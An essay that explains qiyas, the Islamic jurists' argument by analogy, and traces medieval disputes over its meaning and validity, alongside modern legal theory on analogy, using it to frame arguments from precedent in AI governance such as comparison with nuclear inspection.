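# Analogy as inference: the qiyas debate and arguments from precedent in AI governance

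## Qiyas, syllogism, induction and precedent

Qiyas is an argument by which Muslim jurists extend a ruling from a settled case to a new one that shares the reason for the ruling. All four surviving Sunni schools of law accept it as a source of law, ranked after the Quran, the Sunna (the reported words and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad) and the consensus of scholars. Jurists of Twelver Shiism, the largest branch of Shia Islam, traditionally reject it. In Arabic works on logic, *qiyas* also means the syllogism, the form of deduction Aristotle described. Medieval scholars disagreed over which use of the word was the proper one and, separately, over whether a likeness between two cases proves anything.

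People who write about governing artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from precedent. They reason that governments handled an earlier technology in a certain way, that AI resembles that technology, and that governments should therefore handle AI the same way. The jurists who debated qiyas spent centuries studying how such arguments work and how they fail, and they developed an exact vocabulary for the parts of these arguments.

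### Few rules and many cases

Islamic law, as its scholars understood it, covers every human act, from the form of a prayer to business partnerships and homicide, but its source texts are far narrower. Hallaq (1985), in *The Logic of Legal Reasoning in Religious and Non-Religious Cultures*, attributed this to how the texts developed. The Quran came to Muhammad piecemeal, in response to particular needs during his mission, and the Sunna developed in much the same way, so both deal mostly with specific issues and contain few general principles. Hallaq concluded that Islamic law is largely case law, like the English common law.

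In classical Islamic legal theory, human reason discovers God's law and has no power to make it. A jurist facing a new question therefore could not write a new rule, as a modern legislature can, and had to derive the answer from the existing texts. *Rational Force of Analogy/Qiyās in Law* (Komath, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. The jurist could draw a general principle from the texts, or compare the new case with one that the texts already covered. Comparison soon became the main method.

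### The four parts of a qiyas

The standard example is about drink. Grape wine is forbidden. Date wine intoxicates, just as grape wine does. So date wine is forbidden.

The online encyclopedia WikiShia uses this example to show the four parts that legal theorists distinguish. Grape wine is the original case (*asl*), whose status is settled because the Quran contains a command to avoid it. Date wine is the new case (*far'*). The ruling (*hukm*) is the legal status that passes from the original case to the new one, here "forbidden", though in other arguments it might be "obligatory" or "allowed". The operative reason (*'illa*) is the feature of the original case that explains its ruling, here the power to intoxicate.

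*Asl* and *far'* are the ordinary Arabic words for root and branch. Rahman and Iqbal (2016) point out in *Unfolding Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence (I)* that the image can mislead, because date wine is not a kind of grape wine, and only the ruling grows out of the root. They quote the eleventh-century jurist Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi, who defined qiyas as linking a branch to a root by an operative reason and then applying the root's ruling to the branch.

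Most of the difficulty lies in finding the operative reason. Grape wine comes from grapes, intoxicates, and is sometimes red, among other features. If the ban held because wine comes from grapes, date wine would be lawful and fresh grape juice would not. Hallaq considers redness. If redness and intoxication together were the reason for the ban, white wine would be lawful. But white wine is forbidden too, so redness is not part of the reason.

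Sometimes the texts contain the reason for a ruling. Al-Ghazali (2024) gives an example in *The Standard of Knowledge*, a handbook of logic that he wrote in 1095 and that was only recently published in full in English. The Prophet allowed people to use what a cat leaves behind after eating or drinking, and explained that cats are among the animals that "go round among you". Jurists extended the permission to mice, which also go round among people. Mice are timid and cats are friendly, but that difference does not affect the reason the Prophet gave. A relevant difference would be one that affected the reason and so stopped the ruling from extending to the new case.

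One argument about AI has the same four parts. Nuclear energy has an international inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so AI should have one too.

| Part | Date wine | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original case (*asl*) | Grape wine | Nuclear energy |
| New case (*far'*) | Date wine | AI |
| Ruling (*hukm*) | Forbidden | Placed under an international inspectorate |
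| Operative reason (*'illa*) | It intoxicates | Not stated; perhaps that a technology with peaceful uses can also cause disaster across borders |

The jurists' literature contains no such comparison, and applying the scheme here changes two things. The "ruling" is now a policy that governments adopted, whereas the jurists' ruling was a command they attributed to God. The short version of the argument also omits the operative reason, so whoever makes the argument has to supply one.

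### Syllogism, induction and analogy

Al-Ghazali divided proofs into three kinds. His definitions are a convenient starting point because he wrote for readers who knew law better than logic.

A syllogism is a set of statements from which, if one accepts them, another statement necessarily follows. For example, if every intoxicant is wine and every wine is forbidden, then every intoxicant is forbidden. The premises may be open to dispute, but anyone who accepts them must accept the conclusion. The inference goes from a general premise to the cases it covers, so a jurist who accepts both premises can reach the ruling on date wine without comparing it to grape wine. Someone must first show, however, that every intoxicant counts as wine.

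Induction draws a general conclusion from many particular cases. Someone who sees that a great many animals move their lower jaw when they chew might conclude that all animals do. Al-Ghazali's counterexample is the crocodile, which was said to move its upper jaw. Crocodiles actually move their lower jaw, but the logical point stands. Induction yields certainty only if it covers every case. This is usually not feasible, though Hallaq notes that Muslim jurists could sometimes do it because the texts they had to search were finite.

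Analogy (*tamthil*) takes a judgement that holds of one particular case and transfers it to another that resembles it in some respect. Al-Ghazali gives the example of a man who goes to sea expecting to get rich because another man went to sea and got rich. He says the jurists call this kind of inference *qiyas*. He thought it weaker than induction, which draws on many cases.

### Certain and probable

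These scholars graded conclusions as well as arguments. They called a belief certain if it could not possibly be false. The conclusion of a syllogism was certain if its premises were certain. A saying of the Prophet was also certain if it had been passed down by so many people that they could not conceivably have agreed on a lie.

A belief was probable (*zanni*) if a person had good grounds for it but it might still be false. The word did not stand for a number. Al-Ghazali describes the probable as whatever tips the balance for someone hesitating between two options, and he thought nearly all practical life depended on it. He tells of a man whose friends advise him to travel and trade for profit. The man asks how he can know he will make one. They name people who have, and he names others who died on the road or fell victim to robbers. They answer that the successful outnumber the rest, and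 he asks why he could not be one of the unlucky ones. Such a man, al-Ghazali remarks, never makes a profit. Al-Ghazali thought it was the same sort of mistake to demand certainty in law, and equally foolish not to demand it in matters of pure reason.

According to Komath, the tenth-century jurist al-Jassas distinguished legal qiyas from Aristotle's syllogism by how certain its conclusions are. In qiyas, the ruling on the original case is certain, but the ruling a jurist infers for the new case is only probable, so other jurists may contest it. On this view, one can be sure that grape wine is forbidden but have only good reason to think that date wine is.

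For al-Ghazali, the doubt concerns the reason for the ban. An opponent may say that God perhaps banned the drink made from grapes in particular as an act of devotion, not because it intoxicates. Many ritual rules have no reason that people can discern. Al-Ghazali concedes that this is possible, but replies that intoxication is the more likely reason because the law usually serves people's welfare and wine disables the mind. The analogy survives the objection, but its conclusion remains only probable. A jurist could still overturn it by finding a relevant difference between the two drinks, or a third drink that intoxicates and is nevertheless lawful.

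### Three separate questions

Disputes about qiyas run together questions that have little to do with one another:

1. What does the word *qiyas* properly name: analogy, the syllogism, or both?
2. Does a likeness between two cases give anyone grounds to believe that what holds of one holds of the other?
3. May jurists rely on such a likeness when they work out what God's law is?

Five scholars come up often in these disputes. Ibrahim al-Nazzam (died about 845) was a theologian whom historians often regard as the first systematic opponent of legal qiyas. Ibn Hazm of Cordoba (994–1064) also rejected it and accepted only deduction as proof. Al-Ghazali (1058–1111) defended it and brought Aristotle's logic into legal theory. Ibn Qudama (1147–1223), a jurist of the Hanbali school, followed him in this. Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328), of the same school, wrote against the Greek logicians and denied that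 analogy and syllogism differ in strength as kinds of inference.

The question about the word *qiyas* arose largely from translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Philosophy of Language and Logic*, the ruling elite became interested in philosophy under the Abbasid caliphs, who came to power in 750, and translators eventually put Aristotle's own texts into Arabic. They translated his "syllogism" as *qiyas*, a word that jurists were using for their comparisons. Ibn Hazm thought the syllogism was the word's proper sense and analogy a metaphorical one, al-Ghazali and Ibn Qudama thought the reverse, and others held that both senses were proper. Hallaq found that the jurists also used the word for arguments other than analogy, such as the argument that because the Quran forbids saying so much as "fie" to one's parents, beating them must be forbidden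 too.

None of this affects whether any of these arguments is sound. A family tree is a tree only by metaphor, but the relationships it shows are still real. Al-Ghazali said of another term in logic, which people explained in two ways, that the name is not worth contesting once one understands the thing.

Jurists, like traders and doctors, can ask whether likeness is good evidence for a belief, but they also face a question of authority, whether they may use it in sacred law, and the two questions can have different answers. Komath reports that before al-Ghazali, defenders of qiyas relied mainly on revelation, pointing to comparisons in the Quran and in the practice of the Prophet and his companions. The Andalusian jurist Ibn Rushd (died 1126), grandfather of the philosopher known in Europe as Averroes, held that reason permits qiyas and revelation makes it obligatory. Someone who took that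 view could think likeness rather poor evidence and still argue from it out of obedience. Someone else could consistently trust likeness in trade or medicine but keep it out of the law, on the ground that a probable guess about God's will is not good enough.

Many jurists justified qiyas on religious grounds. Arguments from precedent about AI, such as the argument that governments should treat it as they treated nuclear technology, have no such grounds. Their strength depends on how well the similarities between AI and the earlier case support the conclusion.

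## The dispute over what the word qiyas properly means

The usual source for this dispute is a single passage in Ibn Taymiyya's attack on Greek logic. Hallaq translated a shorter Arabic version of the work into English in 1993 as *Against the Greek Logicians*. According to Butterworth's review, Hallaq provides a table that matches his paragraphs to the pages of the standard Arabic texts. The Arabic is also in volume 9 of Ibn Taymiyya's collected fatwas (legal opinions).

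Ibn Taymiyya reported that al-Ghazali, Ibn Qudama and other legal theorists took analogy as the proper sense of qiyas, that Ibn Hazm and others took the syllogism, and that a third group accepted both. He counted most scholars in the third group and agreed with them. Some modern summaries add a fourth group, who took the word to mean induction, but name no members.

Ibn Taymiyya wrote more than two centuries after Ibn Hazm and al-Ghazali died, and he had a stake in the dispute. He thought analogy and syllogism were fundamentally the same inference, which fits well with the claim that both deserve the name qiyas. The views he attributes to the two men are therefore worth checking against their own books.

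### Proper and metaphorical senses

Arabic theorists of language said that a speaker uses a word in its proper sense (*haqiqa*) when he applies it to the thing it was first coined to name, and in a metaphorical sense (*majaz*) when he applies it to something else because the two are connected. The standard example is calling a brave man a lion, where the connection is courage.

They had tests for telling the two apart. One was which meaning comes to a listener's mind first when the context gives no help. Another was whether a speaker can truthfully deny that the word applies. Someone can truthfully say that the brave man is not a lion, but nobody can truthfully say that of the animal.

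The theorists allowed, though, that a word's metaphorical sense can become proper within a profession after long use. Arabic philosophy has many such words. Quintana (2021), in *De la palabra al concepto*, a study of Ibn Hazm's logical terms, mentions *jawhar*, a word of Persian origin that meant "jewel" until translators used it for Aristotle's "substance". By Ibn Taymiyya's time, logicians had been calling the syllogism *qiyas* for some four hundred years, which is probably the best argument that both senses are proper.

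Ibn Taymiyya reported the dispute over *qiyas* in the disputants' terms, though he rejected the distinction between proper and metaphorical speech. Elsewhere he argued that it was a late invention, unknown to the first generations of Muslims.

### The argument from measuring

The argument that *qiyas* properly means analogy starts from the word's literal meaning. The root, Q-Y-S, means "to measure". Abdallah (1985), in *Notes on Ibn Hazm's Rejection of Analogy*, lists measuring the depth of a wound among the senses of the verb. Ibn Qudama gives the example of measuring cloth by the cubit in his handbook of legal theory, *Rawdat al-nazir*.

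In *al-Mustasfa*, the work of legal theory he finished in 1109, al-Ghazali argues that the philosophers misuse the word *qiyas*. He states the ruling on date wine as a syllogism: every intoxicant is forbidden, all date wine intoxicates, so all date wine is forbidden. He does not deny that the conclusion follows, but he objects to calling this *qiyas*, because *qiyas* requires a person to set one thing against another as its equal in some respect. He appeals to ordinary speech, in which Arabs say that one person cannot be "measured against" another in intelligence or descent.

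In an analogy, a jurist measures one case against another, as when he compares date wine with grape wine to see whether they match in the relevant respect. In a syllogism, the reasoner joins two premises, such as "every intoxicant is forbidden" and "date wine intoxicates", and draws a conclusion without measuring one against the other. Ibn Qudama repeats the argument almost unchanged and adds that applying the word *qiyas* to a pair of premises is incorrect.

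Al-Ghazali's argument is persuasive as an account of how Arabic speakers used a common verb. It is weaker as a proof about proper senses, because neither technical sense qualifies under the theorists' own definition. If Arabic speakers first coined the word for measuring cloth and wounds, then using it for a comparison of legal cases already extends it, since a ruling on date wine has no length or depth to measure, and al-Ghazali has shown only that analogy is closer to the original meaning than the syllogism is.

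Ibn Qudama's own example also supports the opposing view. A cubit rod is a standard that a merchant applies to any cloth, and in that respect it looks more like a general premise than like a neighbouring case. Ibn Taymiyya made much the same point. He wrote that *qiyas* is gauging one thing by another, which includes gauging a particular thing by its counterpart or by the general notion that covers them both. On his reading, someone who starts from "every intoxicant is forbidden" is also measuring date wine against a standard.

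The jurists themselves also used the word in different ways. According to Abdallah, al-Shafi'i (767–820), founder of one of the four Sunni schools, seems to have treated *qiyas* and *ijtihad*, a jurist's own effort to find a ruling, as synonyms. Al-Ghazali also rejected that usage, arguing that a jurist can exert himself over a text without comparing anything.

### A translator's choice

Translators had several options for the Arabic name of the syllogism and chose *qiyas*. Quintana traces the choice in a Paris manuscript containing Arabic versions of Aristotle's logical works. In the *Prior Analytics*, where Aristotle sets out the theory of the syllogism, the translator usually renders the Greek *syllogismos* as *qiyas*. In a few places, the translator instead spelled the Greek word in Arabic letters, *sulujismus*, and someone later wrote "al-qiyas" above it as an explanation. The transliteration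 also appears at several points in the *Rhetoric*. A version of the *Metaphysics* uses a third term, *jami'a*, roughly "that which joins".

Any of the three views could have prevailed. Arabic kept the Greek word for "philosopher" as *faylasuf*. If it had also kept *sulujismus*, the jurists and the logicians would have had separate words and little reason to argue over what *qiyas* meant.

Once the choice was made, dictionaries could not settle what qiyas properly means. Edward Lane's nineteenth-century Arabic–English lexicon, which Quintana cites, gives "measure", "comparison", "analogy", a complete syllogism and even the premises of a syllogism taken together. Such a list records how people came to use the word but cannot show which use was the proper one.

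### How well the attributions hold up

In his books on logic, al-Ghazali at first appears to take the opposite side. Al-Hasani (2025), in *Mafhum al-qiyas 'ahd al-Ghazali*, a study of his concept of qiyas, finds that in these books *qiyas* means the syllogism and al-Ghazali lists induction and analogy as separate kinds of argument, so an analogy is not a qiyas.

Another of his logic manuals, *Mihakk al-nazar* (The Touchstone of Reasoning), leaves the same impression. Al-Ghazali opens it by saying that sound qiyas and sound definition tie all the sciences together. He divides knowledge into grasping single notions, such as "world" or "eternal", and affirming or denying one notion of another, as in the judgment that the world is not eternal. In the logic of his day, definition served the first sort and qiyas the second. He ranked analogy below induction, so he can hardly have meant that comparing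 cases holds all the sciences together.

Ibn Taymiyya's report is still right, because it fits *al-Mustasfa*, where al-Ghazali directly discusses what the word means. The most likely explanation for the difference in al-Ghazali's usage is that he used the logicians' vocabulary when he wrote about logic and the jurists' when he wrote about law. He had already noted in *The Standard of Knowledge* that what he called analogy there was what the jurists called qiyas. Ibn Qudama presents no similar difficulty, since his handbook follows *al-Mustasfa* closely on this point.

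Ibn Hazm's position is harder to classify. Durhan (2025), in *İbn Hazm'ın Mantık Teorisinde Analoji Tartışması*, interprets his qiyas as the syllogism and distinguishes it from *qiyas al-tamthil*, reasoning by analogy. A passage in *al-Taqrib*, Ibn Hazm's own introduction to logic, supports this reading. He says that the ancients called the premises of a proof *qiyas*, and complains that the jurists then gave that name to their arbitrary comparisons to make something false look sound. He seems to have had the order backwards, since the jurists were using the word before the translators adopted it to translate Aristotle.

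Ibn Taymiyya ascribed to Ibn Hazm the view that *qiyas* properly means the syllogism and only metaphorically means analogy. This fairly describes Ibn Hazm's attitude, but the wording may well be Ibn Taymiyya's. Quintana finds that Ibn Hazm's terms for the syllogism differ from those of earlier logicians such as al-Farabi (died 950), enough to cause real problems of interpretation. When Ibn Hazm wrote about law, he also freely used *qiyas* for the method he was attacking. He cannot have meant the syllogism, which he trusted. By Abdallah's account, he spent about 448 pages of one book refuting *qiyas* and related methods, and he dismissed it as an innovation of the second Islamic century, roughly the eighth century CE.

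The fourth position, that *qiyas* means induction, has the least support. Ibn Hazm classed the jurists' qiyas as incomplete induction because the jurist moves from one case to another without examining all the cases under the same general term. But this is a criticism of the argument, which a critic could make whatever he thought the word meant. The belief that there was a fourth party may come from a remark like this. Without a named scholar who held that the word means induction, the party's existence remains uncertain.

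### What hangs on the answer

Ibn Hazm thought the word qiyas properly meant the syllogism, and he gave analogy no weight in law. Ibn Taymiyya thought it properly meant both syllogism and analogy, and he considered them equally strong. These two cases might suggest that a scholar's view of the word follows from how strong he thinks analogy is, or the reverse.

Unlike others in the dispute, al-Ghazali reserved the name qiyas for the argument he considered weaker. He gave it to analogy, although he held that analogy's conclusions in law are only probable, and denied it to the syllogism, while granting in the same passage that a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises. This is consistent, because the argument that qiyas means measuring concerns how Arabs use a verb. How far grape wine and date wine resemble each other, and whether that resemblance explains the ban, are separate questions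 about drinks and God's purposes.

A jurist can discuss the strength of the inference without using the word *qiyas*, as the later theologian and jurist Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1210) does in a passage of *al-Mahsul fi 'ilm usul al-fiqh*, a work of legal theory. An objector asks how anyone can define the study of law as knowledge when so much of it is probable opinion. Al-Razi answers that once a jurist thinks it probable that one case shares with another the ground of a ruling, he is certain that he must act on that opinion. Using the word would not make this answer stronger or weaker.

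A shared name can still do damage when a reader slides from one sense to the other:

1. Qiyas yields a conclusion that necessarily follows.
2. The extension of the ban from grape wine to date wine is qiyas.
3. So the ban on date wine necessarily follows.

The first line is true of the syllogism and the second of analogy, so the third does not follow from them. Ibn Hazm suspected his opponents of roughly this trick. Writers can avoid it by saying which argument they mean, whether they think qiyas properly refers to the jurists' analogy or the logicians' syllogism.

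The meaning of the word does matter, but only for reading old texts. Abdallah notes that al-Bukhari, the ninth-century compiler of the most respected Sunni collection of the Prophet's sayings, included a section of traditions that disapprove of personal opinion and qiyas, and that his contemporary al-Darimi gathered similar ones. A jurist who thinks these traditions bind him has to know what the early Muslims meant by qiyas. They cannot have meant Aristotle's syllogism, which had not yet reached Arabic readers. A defender of legal analogy therefore cannot answer these traditions by saying that they condemn the logicians' qiyas. He has to dispute their authenticity, or argue that they condemn only careless comparison or comparison that overrides a text.

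## The view that likeness proves nothing

Jurists who rejected qiyas cited traditions that condemn it, and they also argued that it could not work. Some of their arguments apply only to revealed law, because they depend on what God's commands are like. Others, if sound, count against every inference from one case to a similar one, whether a jurist, a doctor or a government makes it.

Two of the best-known opponents of analogy, al-Nazzam and Ibn Hazm, admired reason and objected to analogy because they thought it was bad reasoning. Al-Nazzam belonged to the Mu'tazila, a theological school known for its confidence in human reason, and *Ibn Hazm's Position on Aristotelian Logic* (Meerasahibu, 2020) counts Ibn Hazm among the most vocal supporters of Aristotle's logic. However, *The Epistemology of Qiyas and Ta'lil* (El-Tobgui, 2000) notes that Mu'tazilites argued on both sides, and that Abu al-Husayn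 al-Basri (died 1044) was among the defenders of analogy.

### Rules that cut across likeness

Al-Nazzam asked how a jurist could be sure of any ruling that revelation does not state. In his best-known example, which Komath reports, classical law allowed a man to look at the hair of a beautiful slave woman, even if it aroused him, but forbade him to look at the hair of a free woman, however plain she was.

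Suppose a jurist knew only the rule about free women. He might reason that the ban exists to prevent lust, that a beautiful slave's hair is at least as likely to cause it, and that the ban must therefore cover her too. He would be wrong, even though by any human measure the case for covering her is stronger than the original.

Classical Islamic law often gives similar cases different rulings. A thief who secretly takes goods above a fairly small value can lose a hand, while a man who openly seizes a fortune does not. A woman who misses prayers and fasts during menstruation makes up the fasts but not the prayers. The law also treats unlike things alike. A worshipper who has no water can purify himself for prayer with dust, even though dust normally makes things dirty. If God's rulings so often differ from what likeness would suggest, a jurist seems to have no grounds for expecting a new case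 to share the ruling of one it resembles.

Defenders of qiyas reasonably answered that a jurist can leave aside the ritual rules he can't explain and extend only the rules whose reasons he can find. The hair example shows that a striking likeness can mislead, but not that likeness is never a guide. The two rulings depend on the women's legal status, which is as much a feature of the cases as their beauty. The jurist who took lust to be the reason for the rulings was wrong, and the rule about slaves would have corrected him if he had known it.

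Despite this answer, al-Nazzam's argument still weakens each legal analogy a little, even if it refutes none. Before a jurist extends a rule, he has to believe that the rule has a discernible reason, and every arbitrary-looking pair gives him some cause to doubt that it does.

His argument has little force outside revealed law. Someone who avoids a mushroom because it looks like a poisonous one may be mistaken, but not because a lawgiver chose to exempt that mushroom. The argument has some force for human legislation, because legislators strike bargains, and a rule that came out of a bargain may have no reason that extends to the next case.

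### Probable reasoning and contradictory rulings

Al-Qadi al-Nu'man was the chief legal theorist of the Fatimids, a Shi'i dynasty that ruled in North Africa in the tenth century. According to Komath, he argued that reasoning from probability inevitably leads to contradictions, and that God's law cannot contain any.

Abdallah describes a dispute that illustrates this argument. The Quran requires a person who kills a believer by accident to perform an expiation, an act that atones for the death. Some jurists inferred that a deliberate killer owes the expiation too, and others denied it. Both views are easy to defend, since one can say that the worse act needs atonement more, or that deliberate killing is too grave for an expiation to put right. If both views were God's law, God would both require the expiation of a deliberate killer and not require it.

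Ibn Hazm made a similar point against the jurist al-Karkhi, who chose between competing analogies by calling one more accurate. Ibn Hazm replied that a valid method does not overturn its own results, so if one analogy can defeat another, analogy as such is invalid.

Al-Nu'man had a political reason to like this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. Law and Religion Forum's *Disagreements of the Jurists* (2015), which carries the publisher's description of his main work on legal theory, presents the book as support for the Fatimids' claim to rule. If jurists cannot settle the law by reasoning, the community needs someone with the authority to settle it, and the Fatimid caliphs claimed that authority.

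The argument from contradiction confuses God's law with jurists' opinions about it. When two jurists contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken, but the law itself may still be consistent. Al-Razi allows for this by holding that a jurist is certain only of his duty to act on his probable opinion. Ibn Hazm's version would also discredit testimony and the reading of texts, since witnesses contradict each other and readers of a single text disagree. Yet a judge who believes the more reliable witness does not conclude that testimony is worthless. Al-Nu'man could reply that such disagreement is why people need an imam, a divinely guided leader, but Ibn Hazm could not, because he recognised no such leader.

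People accept that probable reasoning in medicine or trade leaves room for disagreement, so in those fields the objection is only a warning. When equally good analogies support opposite conclusions, they give no reason to prefer either one.

### Why Twelver jurists rejected qiyas

Aron Zysow argued that the main division in Islamic legal thought is between theories that require certainty in every detail of the law and theories that accept probability. According to the publisher's summary of his *The Economy of Certainty* (1984), the Zahiris (Ibn Hazm's school) required certainty, as did the Twelver Shi'a for much of their history. Jurists who require certainty have to reject qiyas, because even its defenders claim only that its conclusions are probable.

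Twelvers also had less need of qiyas. They believe that after Muhammad's death a line of twelve imams from his family continued to explain the law without error, so they had a much longer period of authoritative teaching to draw on. According to Twelver tradition, the sixth imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq (died 765), said that Satan was the first to use qiyas. In the Quran, Satan refuses to bow to Adam because God made Satan from fire and Adam from clay. Later Twelver jurists accepted some kinds of probable argument but still rejected qiyas, which suggests that the imams' condemnation mattered at least as much to them as the demand for certainty.

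### A law without gaps

The Zahiri school took its name from *zahir*, the apparent meaning of a text. Its founder, Dawud ibn Khalaf (died 883), taught that jurists should follow the plain meaning of the Quran and the authentic traditions. Ibn Hazm, who defended the school in Muslim Spain, argued that jurists therefore have no need for qiyas.

Defenders of qiyas reserved it for cases that no text covers. Ibn Hazm denied that such cases exist. He cited the verse in which God tells the believers, "This day have I perfected your religion for you." In his view, what God commanded is obligatory, what he prohibited is unlawful, and everything else is permitted. A jurist who forbids something because it resembles a forbidden thing is therefore adding his own ban to God's law.

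El-Tobgui sets out the opposing worry that, without qiyas, the properly Islamic part of the law would cover only the cases in the texts, and jurists would have to settle most matters on practical grounds. Ibn Hazm would have rejected this description, because he held that God's silence is itself a ruling that grants permission. His position is coherent if the lawgiver knows everything and has finished legislating, but it does not fit human lawmakers, who fail to foresee some cases and sometimes forget others.

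Ibn Hazm went further than his argument strictly required. El-Tobgui reports that he refused to transfer a ruling to a new case even when the operative reason was known with complete certainty. On that view, the Prophet's remark about cats going round among people explains the rule about cats and gives a jurist no licence to extend it to mice. The idea seems to be that God may have a reason for a ruling in one case without committing himself to the same ruling wherever the reason recurs. (Ibn Hazm could still have allowed people to use a mouse's leavings, provided that no text forbids it.)

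This is probably the hardest of his claims to accept in other fields. If a doctor knows for certain why a drug harmed one patient, and knows that the same cause is present in another, she has learned something about the second patient. Ibn Hazm's refusal to make this kind of inference makes sense only if the lawgiver can decide afresh each time whether a reason leads to a ruling.

### The defence from scripture

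Most early defenders of qiyas answered these objections by appealing to revelation, which could authorize the method whatever its logical weaknesses. Much of Ibn Hazm's long refutation addresses the evidence from revelation piece by piece, and Abdallah discusses a good deal of it.

One verse that defenders of analogy cited describes a community driven from its strongholds, whose people wrecked their own houses. It ends, "learn a lesson, O ye who have eyes." The defenders read the Arabic verb for "learn a lesson," *i'tabiru*, as a command to reason by analogy. Ibn Hazm answered that in that case God had ordered Muslims to wreck their own houses too. The joke is unfair, because the natural lesson is to avoid the conduct that caused the ruin, and a reader who learns it has reasoned from someone else's case to his own. Ibn Hazm had a better argument when he cited other verses where the verb simply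 means to learn a lesson, since drawing a moral from a disaster is very different from having a method for deriving new legal bans.

Two reports about the companions also endorse analogy. In a letter attributed to Umar, the second caliph, he tells his governor Abu Musa al-Ash'ari to learn the similarities between matters and use analogy. A saying attributed to Ali, the fourth caliph, recommends analogy to anyone who knows what the law permits and forbids. Ibn Hazm rejected both as inauthentic because the chains of people who passed them down included unknown or unreliable narrators.

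Defenders also pointed to the choice of Abu Bakr as the first caliph. Muhammad had picked him to lead the prayers during his last illness, and they held that the community had reasoned from that role to the caliphate. Ibn Hazm replied that leading prayers and governing require very different qualifications, and that Muslims chose Abu Bakr because he was qualified to govern. This account is plausible, and a defender of qiyas would reply to a bad analogy in the same way, by pointing out a relevant difference.

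Ibn Hazm cited reports of his own against analogy. In one, a man and a woman brought a legal problem to Ibn Mas'ud, a companion of the Prophet, who told them that God had made everything clear in his book. In another, the eighth-century jurist Malik ibn Anas said that the Prophet used to answer "I do not know" and wait for revelation. Ibn Hazm thought it a grave sin for jurists to do what the Prophet had not allowed himself to do. Defenders of analogy replied that jurists could no longer wait, because revelation had ended with the Prophet's death while conquest and new ways of life kept raising questions.

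Whether the companions used analogy remained unsettled. Ibn Hazm conceded that they sometimes ruled by personal opinion but denied that they ever used analogy. Al-Dhahabi, a fourteenth-century scholar who copied one of Ibn Hazm's works, wrote in the margin that they had. The answer depends largely on what counts as analogy, since one historian might call an opinion reached by thinking of a similar case qiyas, while another might call it plain judgement.

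### Everything resembles everything

Ibn Hazm's most general argument does not depend on God. He observed that everything in the world resembles everything else in some way, so likeness alone cannot support one rule over another. Date wine resembles grape wine in that it intoxicates, but it also resembles vinegar, which is lawful, in that people make it by fermentation.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley reached a similar conclusion in 1954. As Komath quotes him, he argued that however many characteristics two things share, they may differ in any number of other ways. Analogies can illustrate a point and suggest hypotheses, but anyone who offers one as a reason for a principle commits what Beardsley called the fallacy of argument from analogy.

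Beardsley is right that shared features do not guarantee a further one, but no induction guarantees its conclusion. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer imagines a chicken that has heard a bell on 500 days, got food each time, and expects food when she hears it on day 501. The earlier days make food likely without guaranteeing it, and day 501 surely differs from each of them in some way. Few people would call her expectation a fallacy. An analogy from a single case is much weaker than one from 500, but the difference is one of degree.

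Ibn Hazm's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns which likenesses to count. The usual reply is that only relevant likenesses matter, and that in law the relevant likeness is a shared operative reason. He anticipated this reply and argued that if a text gives the reason, the jurist takes his ruling from the text and is not using analogy. He then asked how the jurist could know a reason that no text gives.

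Modern writers on the common law face the same difficulty. *Bad Beginnings* (1996), by the American legal theorist Larry Alexander, discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. English courts had let a man keep banknotes he found on a shop floor, but had awarded gold rings from the bottom of a pool to the landowner. In 1945 a court had to decide who should get a brooch found in a crevice on top of a window frame, in a house the state had requisitioned, and it chose the finder. Sunstein thinks people with quite different theories of justice can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes. Yet the brooch was hidden on private property, as the rings were. Anyone who groups it with the banknotes must think that something else matters more, perhaps that the owner had never lived in the house. Giving that reason means stating at least part of a rule.

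Brewer accepts this and tries to build an account of analogy on it. In Alexander's summary, a judge looks at the earlier cases and guesses at a rule that would sort them. She tests the rule against the purposes that might justify it, adjusting one or the other until they fit, and then applies it to the new case. In 1896, for example, a New York court had to decide whether a steamboat company was liable for goods stolen from a passenger's cabin. Innkeepers were strictly liable for thefts from guests' rooms, but railways were not strictly liable for thefts from sleeping cars. The court treated the steamboat like an inn. One possible rule that would sort the cases this way is that anyone who lets a private room to a traveller for the night is liable for thefts from it.

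Critics object that the final step is an ordinary deduction, which makes the analogy redundant. Brewer replies that the judge could not have found or tested the rule without the earlier cases. This seems a good reply, and it narrows the disagreement with Ibn Hazm to whether settled cases can be evidence for an unstated rule. Ibn Hazm had reasons to deny this in sacred law, since he thought God had stated every rule he wanted people to follow. In other fields people infer unstated rules from cases all the time, and often correctly. Such inferences can still be wrong, and much of the theory of probable qiyas is about how jurists tried to make better ones.

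### Alexander and Posner on legal analogy

Alexander thinks the analogical reasoning that lawyers boast of is a fantasy. He accepts that earlier decisions can rightly bind later courts so far as they lay down rules, but he denies that lawyers have a further method, peculiar to law, of reasoning from case to case by likeness.

His second complaint gives the article its title. As Komath reports it, judges are fallible, so some past decisions are wrong, and a judge who reasons from a wrong decision carries the mistake into the new case. The complaint hardly applies to qiyas, where the original ruling comes from revelation, but it applies fully wherever human beings made the original decision.

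Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, answers that judges who reason without precedents make mistakes too, and that analogy keeps legal change gradual. She notes that these benefits do not depend on analogy having any rational force. Her defence may well be enough for courts, which have reason to value continuity for its own sake, but it gives no reason to think that a conclusion reached by analogy is true.

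Richard Posner, a US federal judge and prolific writer on law, was blunter, calling legal analogy "no kind of reasoning at all" (quoted in Larson, *Law's Enterprise*). Lloyd Weinreb's *Legal Reason* (2005) defends legal analogy as the same valid reasoning that everyone uses in daily life. Posner replied in a 2006 review that analogy is part of legal rhetoric and that Weinreb had confused "how judges think with how they talk". *Analogies* (2006), a post on the law blog Madisonian that quotes the review, objects that judges do much of their thinking while they write their justifications, so their thinking and talking can't be separated so neatly.

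Neither side offers much evidence about how judges actually reason. Even if Posner's claim were true, it would not settle whether likeness is evidence. If every judge decided on other grounds and added the analogy afterwards, the analogy could still be a good argument, just as a politician's insincere argument can be sound.

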